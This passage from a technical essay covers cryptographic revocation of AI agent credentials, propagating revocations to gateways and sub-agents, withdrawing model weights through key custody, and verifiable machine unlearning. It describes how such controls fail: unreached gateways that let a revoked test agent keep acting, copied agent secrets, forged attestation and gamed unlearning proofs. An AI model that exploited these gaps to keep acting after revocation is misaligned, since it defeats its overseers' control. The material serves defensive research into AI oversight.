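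*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations of models, because a better explanation gives a shorter proof and a tighter guarantee. Later work aims at larger networks by proving less. *BlockCert* (2025) issues a certificate for each block of a pre-trained transformer, based on a given set of prompts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about a transformer's attention for all small changes to one input, within a fixed bound. Neither kind of certificate covers everything a hospital might ask.

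Such a guarantee would also need a formal definition of the behaviour. The definition is obvious for a task like naming the largest of four numbers. For safe advice about chest pain, somebody would first have to specify which answers are safe for which patients, precisely enough for a computer to check.

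## Proving revocation status without revealing identity

An attested test score or a policy certificate stays valid after somebody withdraws the permission behind it. Suppose the hospital's drug-ordering agent orders morphine from an outside supplier. Before shipping it, the supplier wants to check that a regulator has licensed the agent and has not since withdrawn the licence. The licence is a credential, the regulator is its *issuer*, the agent is its *holder*, and the supplier is the verifier.

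### What issuers revoke and what a check gives away

An issuer might revoke an agent's permission to place orders, a model version's approval for medical use, or an operator's licence. Issuers sometimes revoke credentials for reasons other than misconduct. W3C's *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (2024), a draft web standard, gives the example of a university that revokes a digital degree certificate because the signing method is no longer secure, although the degree remains valid. A regulator might likewise revoke an agent's credential after a thief copies its key, and issue a new credential the same day.

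The supplier could ask the regulator's server about each credential and get a current answer, but the regulator would learn which suppliers the hospital uses and when it orders. A public list of revoked credential numbers would avoid these queries, but the agent would have to show its number to every supplier. Suppliers could then compare their records, and each could keep looking up the number long after the order.

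*zkRevoke* (Manimaran, Raikwar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for a job applicant. He proves to a company that he works for his current employer, and the company can then keep checking whether he still does. In the same way, a supplier could find out that the hospital had lost its licence for a drug.

Some revocations should be public. When a developer withdraws a faulty model version, everyone who uses it needs to know. A private check is worth the effort when the credential belongs to one customer whose dealings are confidential.

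### What the holder proves

The issuer publishes a commitment R to the set of revoked credentials, together with a date and its signature. The holder then proves this statement in zero knowledge:

I know a credential with identifier id that the issuer has signed, and id is not in the set behind R.

The supplier sees R, the date and any facts the agent reveals, such as "licensed to order controlled drugs". It checks the proof, the issuer's signature on R, and whether the date is recent enough.

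Both halves of the statement must refer to the same identifier. Otherwise, a revoked agent could combine its own signed credential with a proof about somebody else's valid one. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Non-Revocation Token*, a draft specification from an industry body, prevents this by requiring the holder to hide the identifier with the same random numbers in both halves and to derive both from one challenge. In zkRevoke, the proof also includes a nonce from the verifier. Without it, a dishonest supplier could pose as the agent by passing its proof on to another supplier.

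The list also needs protection. Microsoft's *On the revocation of U-Prove tokens* (2016) notes that a revoked user might try to delete her identifier from the list, or an attacker might add another user's to shut them out. If the issuer has signed R, an altered list no longer matches it.

### Finding a gap in a sorted list

Suppose the regulator has revoked credentials 12, 31 and 57. It sorts the numbers, adds 0 and 100 as outer limits, and makes one leaf for each pair of neighbours:

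(0, 12)  (12, 31)  (31, 57)  (57, 100)

It then builds a Merkle tree over the four leaves and signs the root. To show that 40 is not on the list, the holder presents the leaf (31, 57) and the two hashes that connect it to the root. Since 31 and 57 are neighbours in the sorted list, no number between them can be on it. The holder of credential 31 cannot produce such a proof, because 31 does not lie strictly between the two numbers in any leaf.

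If the agent showed all this openly, the supplier would learn the number 40. The agent therefore proves in zero knowledge that it knows a signed number, a leaf and a path such that the number lies between the leaf's two values and the path leads from the leaf to the root. The comparisons are range checks like the one for the trading agent's $10 million cap. The supplier sees only the root of the tree.

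For a million revoked credentials, the proof has to cover about 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree.

A *sparse* Merkle tree avoids the sorting by reserving a position for every credential the issuer might create. In *ShadowPath* (2026), the issuer revokes a credential by writing a fingerprint of it at its position. The holder proves that their credential's position is empty or contains a different fingerprint, without revealing the position. *ShadowPath* can also use a Verkle tree, in which each node has more than two children. With 16 children per node, a tree for a million positions needs 5 levels instead of 20, but a Verkle tree's commitments rely on elliptic curves and a shared setup.

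*The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) combines two trees, one listing everyone with authorisation and the other holding a revocation flag for each of them. A holder proves that it is in the first tree and that its flag in the second is "false".

### Proving that a hidden credential is on the list

Sometimes a holder instead wants to prove that a credential has been on the revoked list since a certain date, without revealing which one. In the sorted tree, the holder would prove that it knows a signed number and a leaf with that number as one of its two values.

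A regulator might require a developer to withdraw an old model before it approves a new one. The developer could then prove that it had done so without revealing which of its unreleased versions it had withdrawn. An auditor who finds an order signed by a hospital's revoked agent might also want to show that the supplier should have refused it, while keeping the hospital's name secret. The auditor would have to use the revocation list that was in force when the supplier accepted the order, because the regulator may have revoked the credential later. The auditor would also need enough of the credential's secret data to make the proof, and the hospital might have to provide that data.

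The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft lists as an open question whether to support proofs that a credential has been revoked. A holder's failure to prove non-revocation doesn't establish revocation, because it can have an innocent cause, such as out-of-date data.

### Compressing the list into one number

An *accumulator* represents a whole set by a single value of fixed size. In an RSA accumulator, which uses the same arithmetic as RSA encryption, each credential has its own prime number. The issuer chooses a large number N that is the product of two secret primes, and a public base g. It multiplies the primes of all revoked credentials to get P, and publishes

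A = g^P mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N.

If the issuer has revoked 3 and 5, P is 15. The holder of 7 can show that its prime is not a factor of P by finding multiples of 15 and 7 that differ by exactly 1:

1·15 − 2·7 = 1

In general, for any prime x that is not a factor of P, there are whole numbers a and b such that

a·P − b·x = 1

The holder calculates B = g^b mod N, and the check is

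A^a = B^x · g (mod N)

The two sides agree because A^a = g^(a·P), and a·P = b·x + 1.

With N = 143 and g = 4, the issuer publishes A = 4^15 mod 143 = 12. The holder of 7 has a = 1 and b = 2, so B = 4^2 = 16. Modulo 143, 16^7 is 3, and 3 times 4 is 12, which matches A.

The holder of 5 would need a·15 − b·5 = 1, which is impossible because the left side is always a multiple of 5. Finding a suitable B some other way would amount to finding a fifth root of g modulo N, and nobody knows a practical way to do this for a large N (in practice, at least 2,048 bits) without knowing its factors. To keep its prime secret, a holder proves in zero knowledge that it knows x, a and B that satisfy the equation, and that the issuer has signed x.

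Each time the issuer revokes a credential, the remaining holders need new evidence. If the issuer adds 11 to the list, P becomes 165, and the holder of 7 has to replace its old values with a = 2 and b = 47, because 2·165 − 47·7 = 1. A Merkle tree has the same drawback, since each new entry changes the root.

Many systems instead accumulate the valid credentials and have holders prove that their credential is in the set. According to Manimaran and colleagues, the identity systems IRMA and AnonCreds work this way.

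### What the proofs cost

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's design divides a registry into blocks of 1,024 credentials, each with its own accumulator. On a 2017 laptop, a holder took 5 milliseconds to make a 368-byte proof, and a verifier took 12 to check it. After every update, the holder also has to download the registry's new state, which is up to 153 KB for a million credentials, and spend up to half a second preparing its data. The verifier needs only the proof and a recent date, not the registry.

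zkRevoke moves much of the updating from the holder to the issuer:

1. The issuer puts a secret random number, the seed, into each credential.
2. For each period, or *epoch*, the credential has a token, Hash(seed, epoch).
3. At the start of each epoch, the issuer publishes the current tokens of all revoked credentials.
4. The holder gives the verifier its tokens for as many epochs as it likes, with zero-knowledge proofs that each token comes from a seed the issuer signed.
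5. In each of those epochs, the verifier looks up the token in the published list. When the tokens run out, it can no longer follow the credential, because it cannot calculate the next token without the seed.

Manimaran and colleagues compared zkRevoke with IRMA, assuming a million credentials, daily epochs and 27 revocations a day. The zkRevoke proof was 164 bytes, against 1,831 for IRMA, and a verifier could check it about six times as fast. Generating a proof took 32 milliseconds with zkRevoke and 8 with IRMA. The largest difference was in the data the holder sent and received over 26 days, which was 4 KB with zkRevoke and 415 KB with IRMA, or 85 KB if IRMA sent each revocation only once.

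The issuer has to recalculate every token each day, and by day 301 it was doing about five times as much computing as it would have done with IRMA. After a year with 10,000 revocations, the list is 320 KB long.

Plasencia and Watanabe, in *An Analysis of Revocation Schemes for Verifiable Credentials*, a working draft, give indicative figures for other methods:

| Method | Size of proof | Time to make it | Time to check it | Main burden of updates |
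|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized Identity Foundation's token | 368 bytes | 5 ms | 12 ms | Holder downloads up to 153 KB |
| zkRevoke (Manimaran and colleagues) | 164 bytes | 32 ms | About six times faster than IRMA | Issuer recalculates the whole list |
| RSA accumulator (Plasencia and Watanabe) | About 512 bytes | 11.5 ms | 14.3 ms | Holder receives about 300 bytes per update |
| Sparse Merkle tree with a zkSNARK (Plasencia and Watanabe) | About 200 bytes | 380 ms | 6.2 ms | Issuer updates the tree, and holder needs a new path |

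The tests used different computers, so small differences between the rows mean little. All of these proofs are quick enough for an agent to attach one to each order, because the statement being proved is tiny compared with a neural network's computation.

The total time depends on the size of the list as well as the proof. In a web browser, Plasencia and Watanabe took two minutes to rebuild a tree of a million valid credentials, and 4.6 seconds to rebuild a sparse tree of 2,048 revoked ones. Since issuers usually revoke only a small share of credentials, proving that a credential is not on the revoked list is often faster overall, even though the proof itself takes slightly longer.

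Flamini, Ranise and colleagues (2025) analysed and measured accumulators for digital identity wallets and found their performance comparable with that of existing ways to revoke certificates. The technical specifications for the European Union's digital identity wallet have since added anonymous credentials, and they single out four constructions for private revocation. In *Comparing Privacy-Preserving Revocation for the EUDI Wallet*, Flamini, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) tested all four on server hardware and a smartphone and found that none was best in every respect.

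### Status lists and short-lived credentials

Two simpler methods need no zero-knowledge proof. The first is a *status list*, which has one bit for each credential, 0 for valid and 1 for revoked. The agent gives the supplier its credential's number, such as 48,213, and the supplier downloads the whole list and reads the bit at that position. The issuer can't tell which bit the supplier wanted.

A list for a million credentials takes up 125 KB before compression. Plasencia and Watanabe give a compressed size of 8 KB for a case in which the issuer has revoked 5% of the credentials. That figure is too low, because a list with 5% of its bits set at random needs at least about 36 KB on average, whatever the compression method. Even the full 125 KB is a small download for a supplier.

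This method hides the agent's dealings from the issuer, but because the position number never changes, suppliers can still compare numbers and look them up later. The Dynamic Status List, a protocol from a European blockchain project, was an attempt to fix this. Manimaran and colleagues report that it has a confirmed flaw that lets verifiers accept fake tokens, and that fixing the flaw would require significant changes.

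A *short-lived credential* expires after perhaps a day or an hour, and the issuer revokes it by declining to renew it. The supplier checks only a signature and an expiry date, which takes about a millisecond. The issuer does more work, because with daily renewal a million holders need 365 million credentials a year. If the issuer's server is down for too long, every agent loses its permission.

Frequent renewal suits software better than people, because an agent can fetch new credentials automatically and is usually online. But a short expiry time alone does not make a credential anonymous. If the agent shows the same credential to two suppliers, they can recognise it, and the issuer can recognise any ordinary credential it has signed. Preventing both requires a signature scheme that lets the agent prove it has a signature without showing the signature itself.

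Short-lived credentials are probably the best choice for an agent that deals with a few known suppliers. The zero-knowledge methods become more attractive when the agent deals with many parties and doesn't want to identify itself to them.

### The freshness window

A non-revocation proof shows that the agent was not on a particular version of the revocation list. Suppose the regulator publishes a new list every hour and revokes the agent at 10:01. The agent isn't on the 10:00 list, so it can keep making valid proofs until 11:00. If it places an order every ten seconds, it can place more than 350 orders in that time.

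The window in which a revoked agent can still pass can be longer than the interval between lists. A supplier that accepts any list less than three hours old would accept the ten o'clock list until one in the afternoon, so an agent revoked just after ten could pass for almost three hours. The supplier decides how much risk to take by setting this age limit, but it can't make the window shorter than the issuer's publishing interval.

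With daily epochs, as in the zkRevoke tests, the window is up to a day. Manimaran and colleagues suggest epochs of minutes or hours in practice. Shorter epochs require more published lists, and the holder has to prove more tokens to cover the same number of days. The supplier also has to fetch the new list in every epoch, because the holder's tokens remain mathematically correct after the issuer revokes the credential.

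An online query leaves almost no time in which a revocation can go unnoticed, so a supplier could accept proofs for bandages and ask the regulator directly about morphine. Plasencia and Watanabe suggest a similar combination for emergencies. The regulator would then learn about the morphine orders, which it may be entitled to know about anyway.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, warn that a request that was allowed at the check may no longer be allowed when the system carries it out. If the supplier checks the agent on Monday and ships on Thursday, it should check again before shipping.

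### How small groups undo the anonymity

The supplier learns from a valid proof that its customer is one of the holders whose credentials the issuer has not revoked. This reveals little about the customer's identity if the regulator has licensed 400,000 agents, but if it has licensed only five, the supplier can probably identify the customer from a delivery address or the agent's network address.

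Each fact the agent reveals narrows the group of agents it could be. Of 400,000 licensed agents, perhaps 300 are allowed to order controlled drugs for children, and only two of those might be in the hospital's region. Plasencia and Watanabe say a status list needs about 100,000 credentials to give reasonable privacy, and they warn that timing and frequent updates can weaken that privacy.

Suppose the regulator revokes only one credential between ten and eleven, and one of the supplier's regular customers stops ordering at eleven. The supplier can guess which customer lost its licence without breaking any cryptography. An unusual revocation list date can also identify an agent, for instance if no other agent is still using yesterday's list. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft therefore considers letting holders prove that the date falls in an acceptable range instead of revealing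 it.

The agent can also reveal its identity when it collects the data for its proof. If it asks a server for the Merkle path of credential 40, the request reveals to the server who holds that credential. The agent can avoid this by downloading the whole list or a large block of it.

The most capable AI models come from a few developers, each with a small number of current versions. If only ten models are approved, hiding which one an agent uses gives little privacy, and the style of its messages might identify it anyway. Proofs that hide identity are useful for the credentials of individual agents or customers, because there are many of them.

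### What the issuer can still do

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't remove the need to trust the issuer. A regulator can leave a dangerous agent off the revoked list as a favour to its operator, and the agent's proofs will still be valid. Suppliers can't detect this. If the regulator wrongly revokes an agent, the hospital notices at once because the agent can no longer make a proof. But the hospital has to appeal to the regulator or a court to get the revocation reversed.

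The issuer can also misuse the list to identify someone. It could send one supplier a list that revokes only the hospital's credential, and see whether the next customer fails the check. As with software measurements, a public log would expose this if agents refuse to make proofs about commitments missing from the log.

What else the issuer could do depends on the construction. In zkRevoke, the issuer knows every seed, so if a supplier passes on a token, the issuer can work out whose it is. Manimaran and colleagues assume that issuers don't share such information with verifiers. They also let the issuer run the proof system's trusted setup, whose secrets would let it forge proofs. With an RSA accumulator, anyone who knows the factors of N can make a revoked credential look valid. An issuer that can sign new credentials has little need to do either, but a thief who stole only the setup secrets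 or the factors could help revoked agents pass the revocation check.

zkRevoke also gives limited protection against suppliers that cooperate. If the agent shows two suppliers its token for the same day, both receive the same value and can link their records. The remedy is to give each credential several seeds, but the revoked list then grows in proportion.

### Credentials for AI agents

No zero-knowledge revocation scheme for AI agents or models is known to be in production. The survey by Otsuka and colleagues describes zero-knowledge proofs as an emerging way for agents to reveal only selected facts from a credential, but includes no zero-knowledge scheme for revocation.

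Most organisations have the more basic problem that their agents lack identities of their own. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. An issuer can't revoke one agent's access without cutting off every other agent that uses the same key.

Where agents do have their own credentials, short-lived ones are the most developed. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, checks properties of a program, such as the hash of its software image, before issuing it a temporary certificate. The payments company Block runs a system based on SPIFFE in production. The certificate's short life solves the revocation problem, but the certificate doesn't provide anonymity because it identifies the program to whoever checks it.

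*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025), by Ken Huang and colleagues, ties an agent's identity to its model. As Otsuka and colleagues describe it, the identity document contains hashes of the model's parameters and the software version, so any change to the model invalidates the identity. This protects against an operator that swaps the model after getting its licence. It doesn't replace revocation, because an unchanged model can also be revoked.

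The prototype by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández is closer to a private check. An agent proves in zero knowledge that it holds a registered secret and that its planned actions comply with a policy. A gateway then confirms that the request is recent and its nonce is unused. The proof is 805 bytes and takes about 352 milliseconds to generate, including program startup. The prototype has no revocation check, so an agent could still produce a valid proof after the issuer had withdrawn its permission. The developers could add one by including a commitment to the revoked set in the public part of the statement and extending the proof to show that the agent's identifier is not in the set.

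Otsuka and colleagues also ask whether cryptographic checks are practical for large numbers of agents, since nobody has measured the overhead at that scale. They cite a ratio of 144 machine identities to every human one in large companies. At that ratio, a hospital with 1,000 staff would have 144,000 machine identities. If each made one proof a minute, the Decentralized Identity Foundation's method would need about 12 laptops like the one in its test, while the slower sparse-tree proof would need more than 900 desktop computers. An agent can reduce the computing load by proving its status once per session instead of once per action.

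Copying is a harder problem, because anyone who obtains an agent's secret data can run a hundred copies, each able to prove that the credential is valid. The holder can make copying more difficult by keeping the secret inside a trusted execution environment, though it is still exposed to physical attacks on the chip. When the issuer revokes the credential, all the copies fail the next check, but they may keep running and acting wherever nobody checks.

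Private revocation is well established outside AI. According to Jeudy and Sanders (2025), billions of chips contain EPID, a scheme that lets each chip sign messages anonymously. To revoke a chip, the authority puts one of its signatures on a list, and every later signature must include a proof that the signing key produced none of the listed signatures. The authority doesn't need to know which chip it is revoking. A similar scheme for AI agents would let a supplier report a fraudulent order and have the responsible agent excluded, even if nobody knew whose agent it was.

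## Making a revocation take effect: agents, weights and training data

When the regulator revokes the licence of the hospital's drug-ordering agent, the agent can no longer produce a non-revocation proof, but it keeps running and can still act wherever nobody asks for one. Proposals for licensing AI systems tend to go no further than the published list. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) describes a signed licence for each deployment. A regulator could revoke the licence by publishing a new status that hospitals, insurers and infrastructure operators can see, but somebody would still have to switch the system off.

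### Permissions that gateways remember

Agents usually reach files, databases and ordering systems through gateways, which check whether each call is allowed. Asking the issuer every time is slow, so gateways often rely on a cached copy of the permission. After a revocation, every gateway must receive notice that its copy is out of date.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide this process into six stages:

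| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The issuer's server has queued a signed notice |
| C2 | A receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway on an agreed list has begun to refuse the permission and returned a receipt |
| C5 | During an agreed period, no action under the old permission has taken effect through those gateways |

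They count a revocation as complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. When an identity system reports success at C2 or C3, the report is accurate for that system's part of the revocation, but an administrator may take it to mean that the agent has stopped.

To measure the difference, they set up eight gateways on Amazon's cloud and two receivers, each passing notices to four of the gateways. They then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways and left everything else working. That receiver acknowledged and stored every revocation, but its four gateways received none of them. Those gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them (of 225 in total), and each call created a real file or database row. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. Once the connection was restored, the gateways refused every call.

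The share of calls that got through, 49.78%, follows from how the experiment assigned calls to gateways, so it does not estimate how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment shows that C3 is compatible with a complete failure at half the gateways. A monitoring system that covers only the first four stages cannot detect this failure, because its evidence would be the same if every gateway had received the notice.

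A second test used a live agent working on file and database tasks. When revocation worked, the agent made 31 further calls, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault in place, it made 344, of which 145 changed something. The agent completed its task in only 4 of 60 runs, so the test is better evidence of what a revoked agent attempts than of what a competent one would achieve.

Liu and colleagues also wrote a monitor that collects the receipts and compares them with independent records of files and database rows. If it detects a forbidden action, a receipt that arrives later cannot clear the violation. Its verdict covers only the gateways, calls and period on the agreed list, and a gateway left off the list could still be accepting the old permission.

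No protocol can deliver a revocation to an unreachable gateway. The hospital can limit the damage by making cached permissions expire quickly, so that a gateway that receives no updates starts refusing calls after, say, five minutes. As with short-lived credentials, an outage then also stops agents whose permission has not been revoked.

### Sub-agents and actions already under way

Agents also pass on their authority. The ordering agent might give a sub-agent permission to compare prices and confirm orders, and the sub-agent's credential may stay valid longer than the one it came from. AIP, a proposed identity protocol for agents hosted by the IETF (2026) as an Internet-Draft, extends an agent's revocation to all its sub-agents, but the revocation can take up to a set time limit to reach them.

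Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which an action still takes place after all the usual signs of a stop. In the hospital example, the agent has reserved morphine with the supplier and left a message in a queue for the sub-agent to confirm the order. An administrator then cancels the task, gets an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's token, and sees its process exit. But the message is still in the queue, and an hour later the sub-agent picks it up and confirms the order.

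The three signs were accurate but limited. In MCP and A2A, two protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another, cancellation is a request that the other side tries to carry out. Revoking a token invalidates that token, but it doesn't invalidate a credential derived from it or cancel an order the supplier has already accepted in part. A process exiting shows only that one process has ended.

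Zhu and Wang propose conditions under which an administrator could conclude that a grant of authority can no longer cause a new action. They call the original grant the *root*, and each place where an action takes effect, such as the supplier's order system, a *sink*.

1. *Cut the root.* A central ledger retires the current version of the grant. From then on, nobody can use it to issue or widen a permission. In the same step, the ledger freezes the list of messages that agents have sent under the grant.
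2. *Fence every sink.* Each order system installs a rule that refuses any request relying on the retired grant. If it accepted an order after the cut but before the fence, it signs a receipt for that order.
3. *Account for every message.* Each message on the frozen list must have exactly one outcome: a known task accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired. The check compares individual messages and not totals, since one lost message and one duplicate would leave the total unchanged.
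4. *Combine the evidence.* Each service signs a report, and a verifier reaches one of three verdicts: stopped, not stopped, or indeterminate. A service that fails to answer leaves the verdict at indeterminate, however long the verifier waits.

The sub-agent may also be working for the hospital's pharmacy under a separate grant. Shutting it down would interrupt legitimate work, but leaving it running could let it finish the revoked order under the pharmacy's name. The protocol therefore lets a task continue only if the sub-agent formally switches it to the other grant, which must be sufficient by itself and cover exactly the same remaining work. If an action needed both grants from the start, retiring either one stops it.

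Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases, some of which compared ways of stopping a worker process that had already scheduled an action. In both cases with cancellation alone, the action took effect after the worker had acknowledged the cancellation. It also took effect in the one case with a cut and no fence. With a cut and a fence, the sink rejected the action both times. It also rejected it after a restart and when a process tried to use out-of-date records. The output of a separately written checker matched all 17 results, and the checker rejected 44 deliberately falsified records.

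These tests ran on one local system and called no outside service, so they support the protocol's logic but don't show whether real suppliers could follow it. A supplier would have to list its pending work and install a fence on request. If it offers neither, the verdict remains "indeterminate", and Zhu and Wang prove that no analysis of the remaining evidence can reliably do better. A verdict of "stopped" also does not undo earlier actions, so if the supplier shipped the morphine before installing the fence, the hospital has to send it back.

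### Withdrawing a model by refusing its key

A model version has no credential of its own, but its owner can keep the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to attested servers. Refusing the key to new servers only partly withdraws the model, because servers that already have the key could keep running it for months. The model is fully withdrawn only once those servers' permission to run it has lapsed.

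The Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is an open specification for this. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving software. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key server, both sign it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a server must renew its authorisation at set intervals or stop serving and wipe the key. To withdraw a version, the custodian refuses all renewals. If the interval is an hour, every server that follows the rules stops within about an hour.

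The design is meant for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, who also wrote the foundation's article, as saying "WCM protects the model from the customer".

The lapse works only if the serving software enforces it, so whoever approves a measurement has to check that part of the code. The server also needs a clock that its owner can't slow down, because a slow clock would delay the lapse. Wiping only the key leaves the decrypted weights in memory, where the program could keep using them. The Agentic AI Foundation article concedes that a change of state in a Python program does not show that a production server has wiped its memory. It adds that if an approved program can export the weights, it can still do so after attestation.

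The public demonstration runs the key server and the model server as one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key, so it proves less than its name might suggest. The key server released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a modified one. A test suite of 91 checks also passes, but it uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic checks on GPUs. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. That is more relevant evidence, though it comes from the vendor.

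### Copies beyond the key server's reach

Refusing a key has no effect on anyone who already has the weights in readable form, including everyone who has downloaded an open model. The model's developer can sign a withdrawal notice, and download sites can remove the files. A hospital whose software checks for such notices would stop using the model, but nothing compels other users to stop.

Closed weights can also leak. Anthropic points out that inference needs full access to the weights, so they must be readable somewhere on the machine that runs the model. An intruder who breaks into the serving software, or an owner who attacks the chip, may be able to copy them there. Someone who extracts a chip's attestation key can also forge a report to get the weights' decryption key.

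Suppose the regulator orders a provider to delete a withdrawn model. The provider overwrites its disks in front of an inspector and hands over signed logs of every step. The inspector would see the same thing if an employee had copied the file to a disk at home the year before. Evidence of deletion can show that the model was erased from particular disks and machines, but it cannot rule out a copy on some other device. No cryptographic method can rule one out either, because copying a file does not change the original.

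The best available substitute is evidence about custody. If the weights have only ever been readable inside attested machines, and the approved software had no way to export them, destroying the last key makes all the encrypted copies useless. These conditions must have held since training began, before the weights were encrypted for customers, so the evidence has to cover the training cluster, its backups and everyone who could log in.

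### What it means to prove unlearning

A patient who let a developer train a diagnostic model on her medical record may later withdraw her consent. Deleting the record from the developer's database does not remove its influence on the model's weights. *Machine unlearning* means changing the trained model to remove that influence. Retraining the model from scratch without the record does this exactly, but takes a lot of computation for a large model. Other methods approximate the result with less computation, for instance by subtracting the changes the record caused during training.

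The patient can't check this by inspecting the weights. Suppose a model's only parameter is the average of its training data. It would learn the value 4 from 2, 4 and 6, and also from 2 and 6, so the parameter doesn't show whether the number 4 was in the data. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, presented at the SaTML conference in 2025, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues cite research showing that different datasets can also lead to the same weights in machine-learning models. They therefore define verifiable unlearning by what the developer did rather than by what the weights look like.

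Under this definition, the developer publishes a commitment to the model, to the list of training records and to a list of removed records. It then has to supply three kinds of proof:

- Whenever it adds data, it proves that it trained the model on the committed records by the agreed method.
- When the patient asks for deletion, it proves that it ran the agreed unlearning method, moved her record to the removed list and updated the model.
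- It gives her a separate proof that her record is absent from the new training set.

The first proof is necessary because a developer that lied about the original training could "unlearn" the record from a model that nobody uses. Each proof starts from the previous commitment, and the removed list can only grow. Every later training proof must show that the two lists have no record in common, so the developer can't put the record back later. Somebody has to keep checking these proofs, and the patient could leave that to an auditor.

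Eisenhofer and colleagues built the system with zero-knowledge proof tools and tested it on very small models. For a linear model trained on 100 records, proving the removal of ten took about five minutes with full retraining and 53 seconds with the fastest approximate method. The proof of absence took less than a second. Proving the training of a neural network with four hidden neurons took 24 minutes, so the method is far from usable on a language model.

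The proof of absence covers one exact record, identified by its hash. If the developer holds a second copy of the patient's history with a date in another format, that copy has a different hash, so the proof is still valid. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2026) points to a subtler attack on retraining. Training normally processes records in random batches, but a dishonest developer can instead choose batches of permitted records that push the weights in almost the same direction as the deleted records would have. The proof still verifies, even though the model reflects the deleted data.

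### ZK-APEX

Maheri and colleagues reduce the computation needed by proving a much simpler operation than training. They also have users' devices produce the proof, which is usually the company's role. A company distributes a model to phones or other devices, and each device adapts its copy to its owner's private data. When the company has to remove some of its original training data, each device must prove that it has updated its copy, without revealing the adapted weights.

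1. The company estimates how much each weight contributes to the model's performance on the data it wants to remove. It publishes a *mask*, a list of the weights that matter most, covering 4% of the weights in certain layers of the image model they tested.
2. The device sets those weights to zero. This also damages what the model has learned from its owner.
3. The device repairs the damage by adjusting the remaining weights. A formula gives the adjustment that should harm performance on the owner's data least, so no further training is needed.
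4. The device proves in zero knowledge that the masked weights are zero, that the new weights equal the old ones plus the adjustment, and that the adjustment satisfies the formula.

The proof needs only additions and multiplications and contains no random choices for a cheat to exploit. For ViT-B/16, an image classifier from Google, generating the proof took about two hours and 0.7 GB of memory on a 32-core server. The proof was about 400 MB in size and took ten minutes to check. The team estimates that proving a full retraining would take 25 million hours, or nearly 2,900 years.

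The classifier's accuracy on the removed images fell from 89.5% to 50.2%, almost the same as the 50.1% it reached after exact retraining. The 50.1% is surprising because the removed images were a random 2.6% of the training set, and a model trained on the rest would normally recognise most of them. Accuracy on the owner's images fell from 81.0% to 74.3% when the device applied the mask, and the repair raised it to 80.9%.

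The team also tried the method on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. Accuracy on the owner's data was 77.4% at first, 71.6% after masking and 75.6% after the repair. The abstract reports about 70% "recovery of original accuracy", which is easy to misread because the figure is the share of the accuracy lost to masking that the method recovered. The repaired model kept nearly 98% of its original accuracy.

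One weakness is that the formula uses a matrix that the device calculates from its owner's data. The proof ties the matrix to a commitment, but its equations do not show that the device calculated the matrix correctly from that data. If the device could choose the matrix after seeing the mask, it could make almost any adjustment satisfy the formula, including one that restores some of what the mask removed. Requiring the device to commit to the matrix before the company publishes the mask would make this much harder.

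### A procedure that ran and a capability that is gone

Maheri and colleagues state that their proof covers the unlearning procedure but does not cryptographically guarantee forgetting. They measure forgetting by experiment, partly with an attack that uses the model's outputs to infer whether an image was in its training data. The attack scored 54.0 before unlearning and 50.2 after, where 50 is chance. Because it could barely detect the images even when the model had been trained on them, the later score is weak evidence that the model has forgotten them.

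The language model shows that removing training data does not necessarily remove a capability. The team removed some of its training examples in the programming language Scala, and its accuracy at predicting those examples fell from 65.3% to 61.8%. Exact retraining, which by definition leaves no trace of the examples, still gave 61.5%, because the retrained model learned to write Scala from the many examples that remained.

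This is acceptable to the patient, who wants her record out of the model and does not mind that it can still diagnose chest pain from other people's records. The same proof would be nearly worthless to a regulator that wants a model to lose a dangerous skill. The regulator would have to test for the skill directly, and even if the tests failed to elicit it, another prompt or further training might bring it back.

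Neither unlearning system proves that the developer or device has erased the old model. As a weaker safeguard, every later answer can come with evidence that ties it to the new weights through the new commitment. A customer who checks this evidence will notice if the old model is still in service.

| What someone revokes | What evidence can prove | What the verifier must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
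| An agent's credential | The credential is on the issuer's current list | Everyone who deals with the agent checks the list |
| A running agent's authority | The listed gateways and sinks refuse it, and every listed message has an outcome | The lists are complete, and the services report honestly |
| A model version with encrypted weights | The key server has refused renewal, and the attested software is programmed to stop without it | The chips, clock and code are sound, and nobody has copied the weights or a key |
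| A model with open or leaked weights | The developer has signed a withdrawal notice | Everyone with a copy stops using it |
| A training record | The agreed unlearning procedure ran, and that exact record is absent from the committed dataset | The procedure removes the record's influence, no variant of it remains, and the old model is out of use |
| A capability | The model did not show it in a particular set of tests | No other prompt or further training brings it back |

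## Verification between rivals who trust no common chip

Suppose the United States and China agree that their large data centres will run only approved AI models, and only for permitted uses. Each state is then the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's. Either government could order its chipmakers and cloud companies to help it cheat, so a signature from any company under its control is weak evidence. The verifier could also use an inspection to steal the prover's model weights and customer data.

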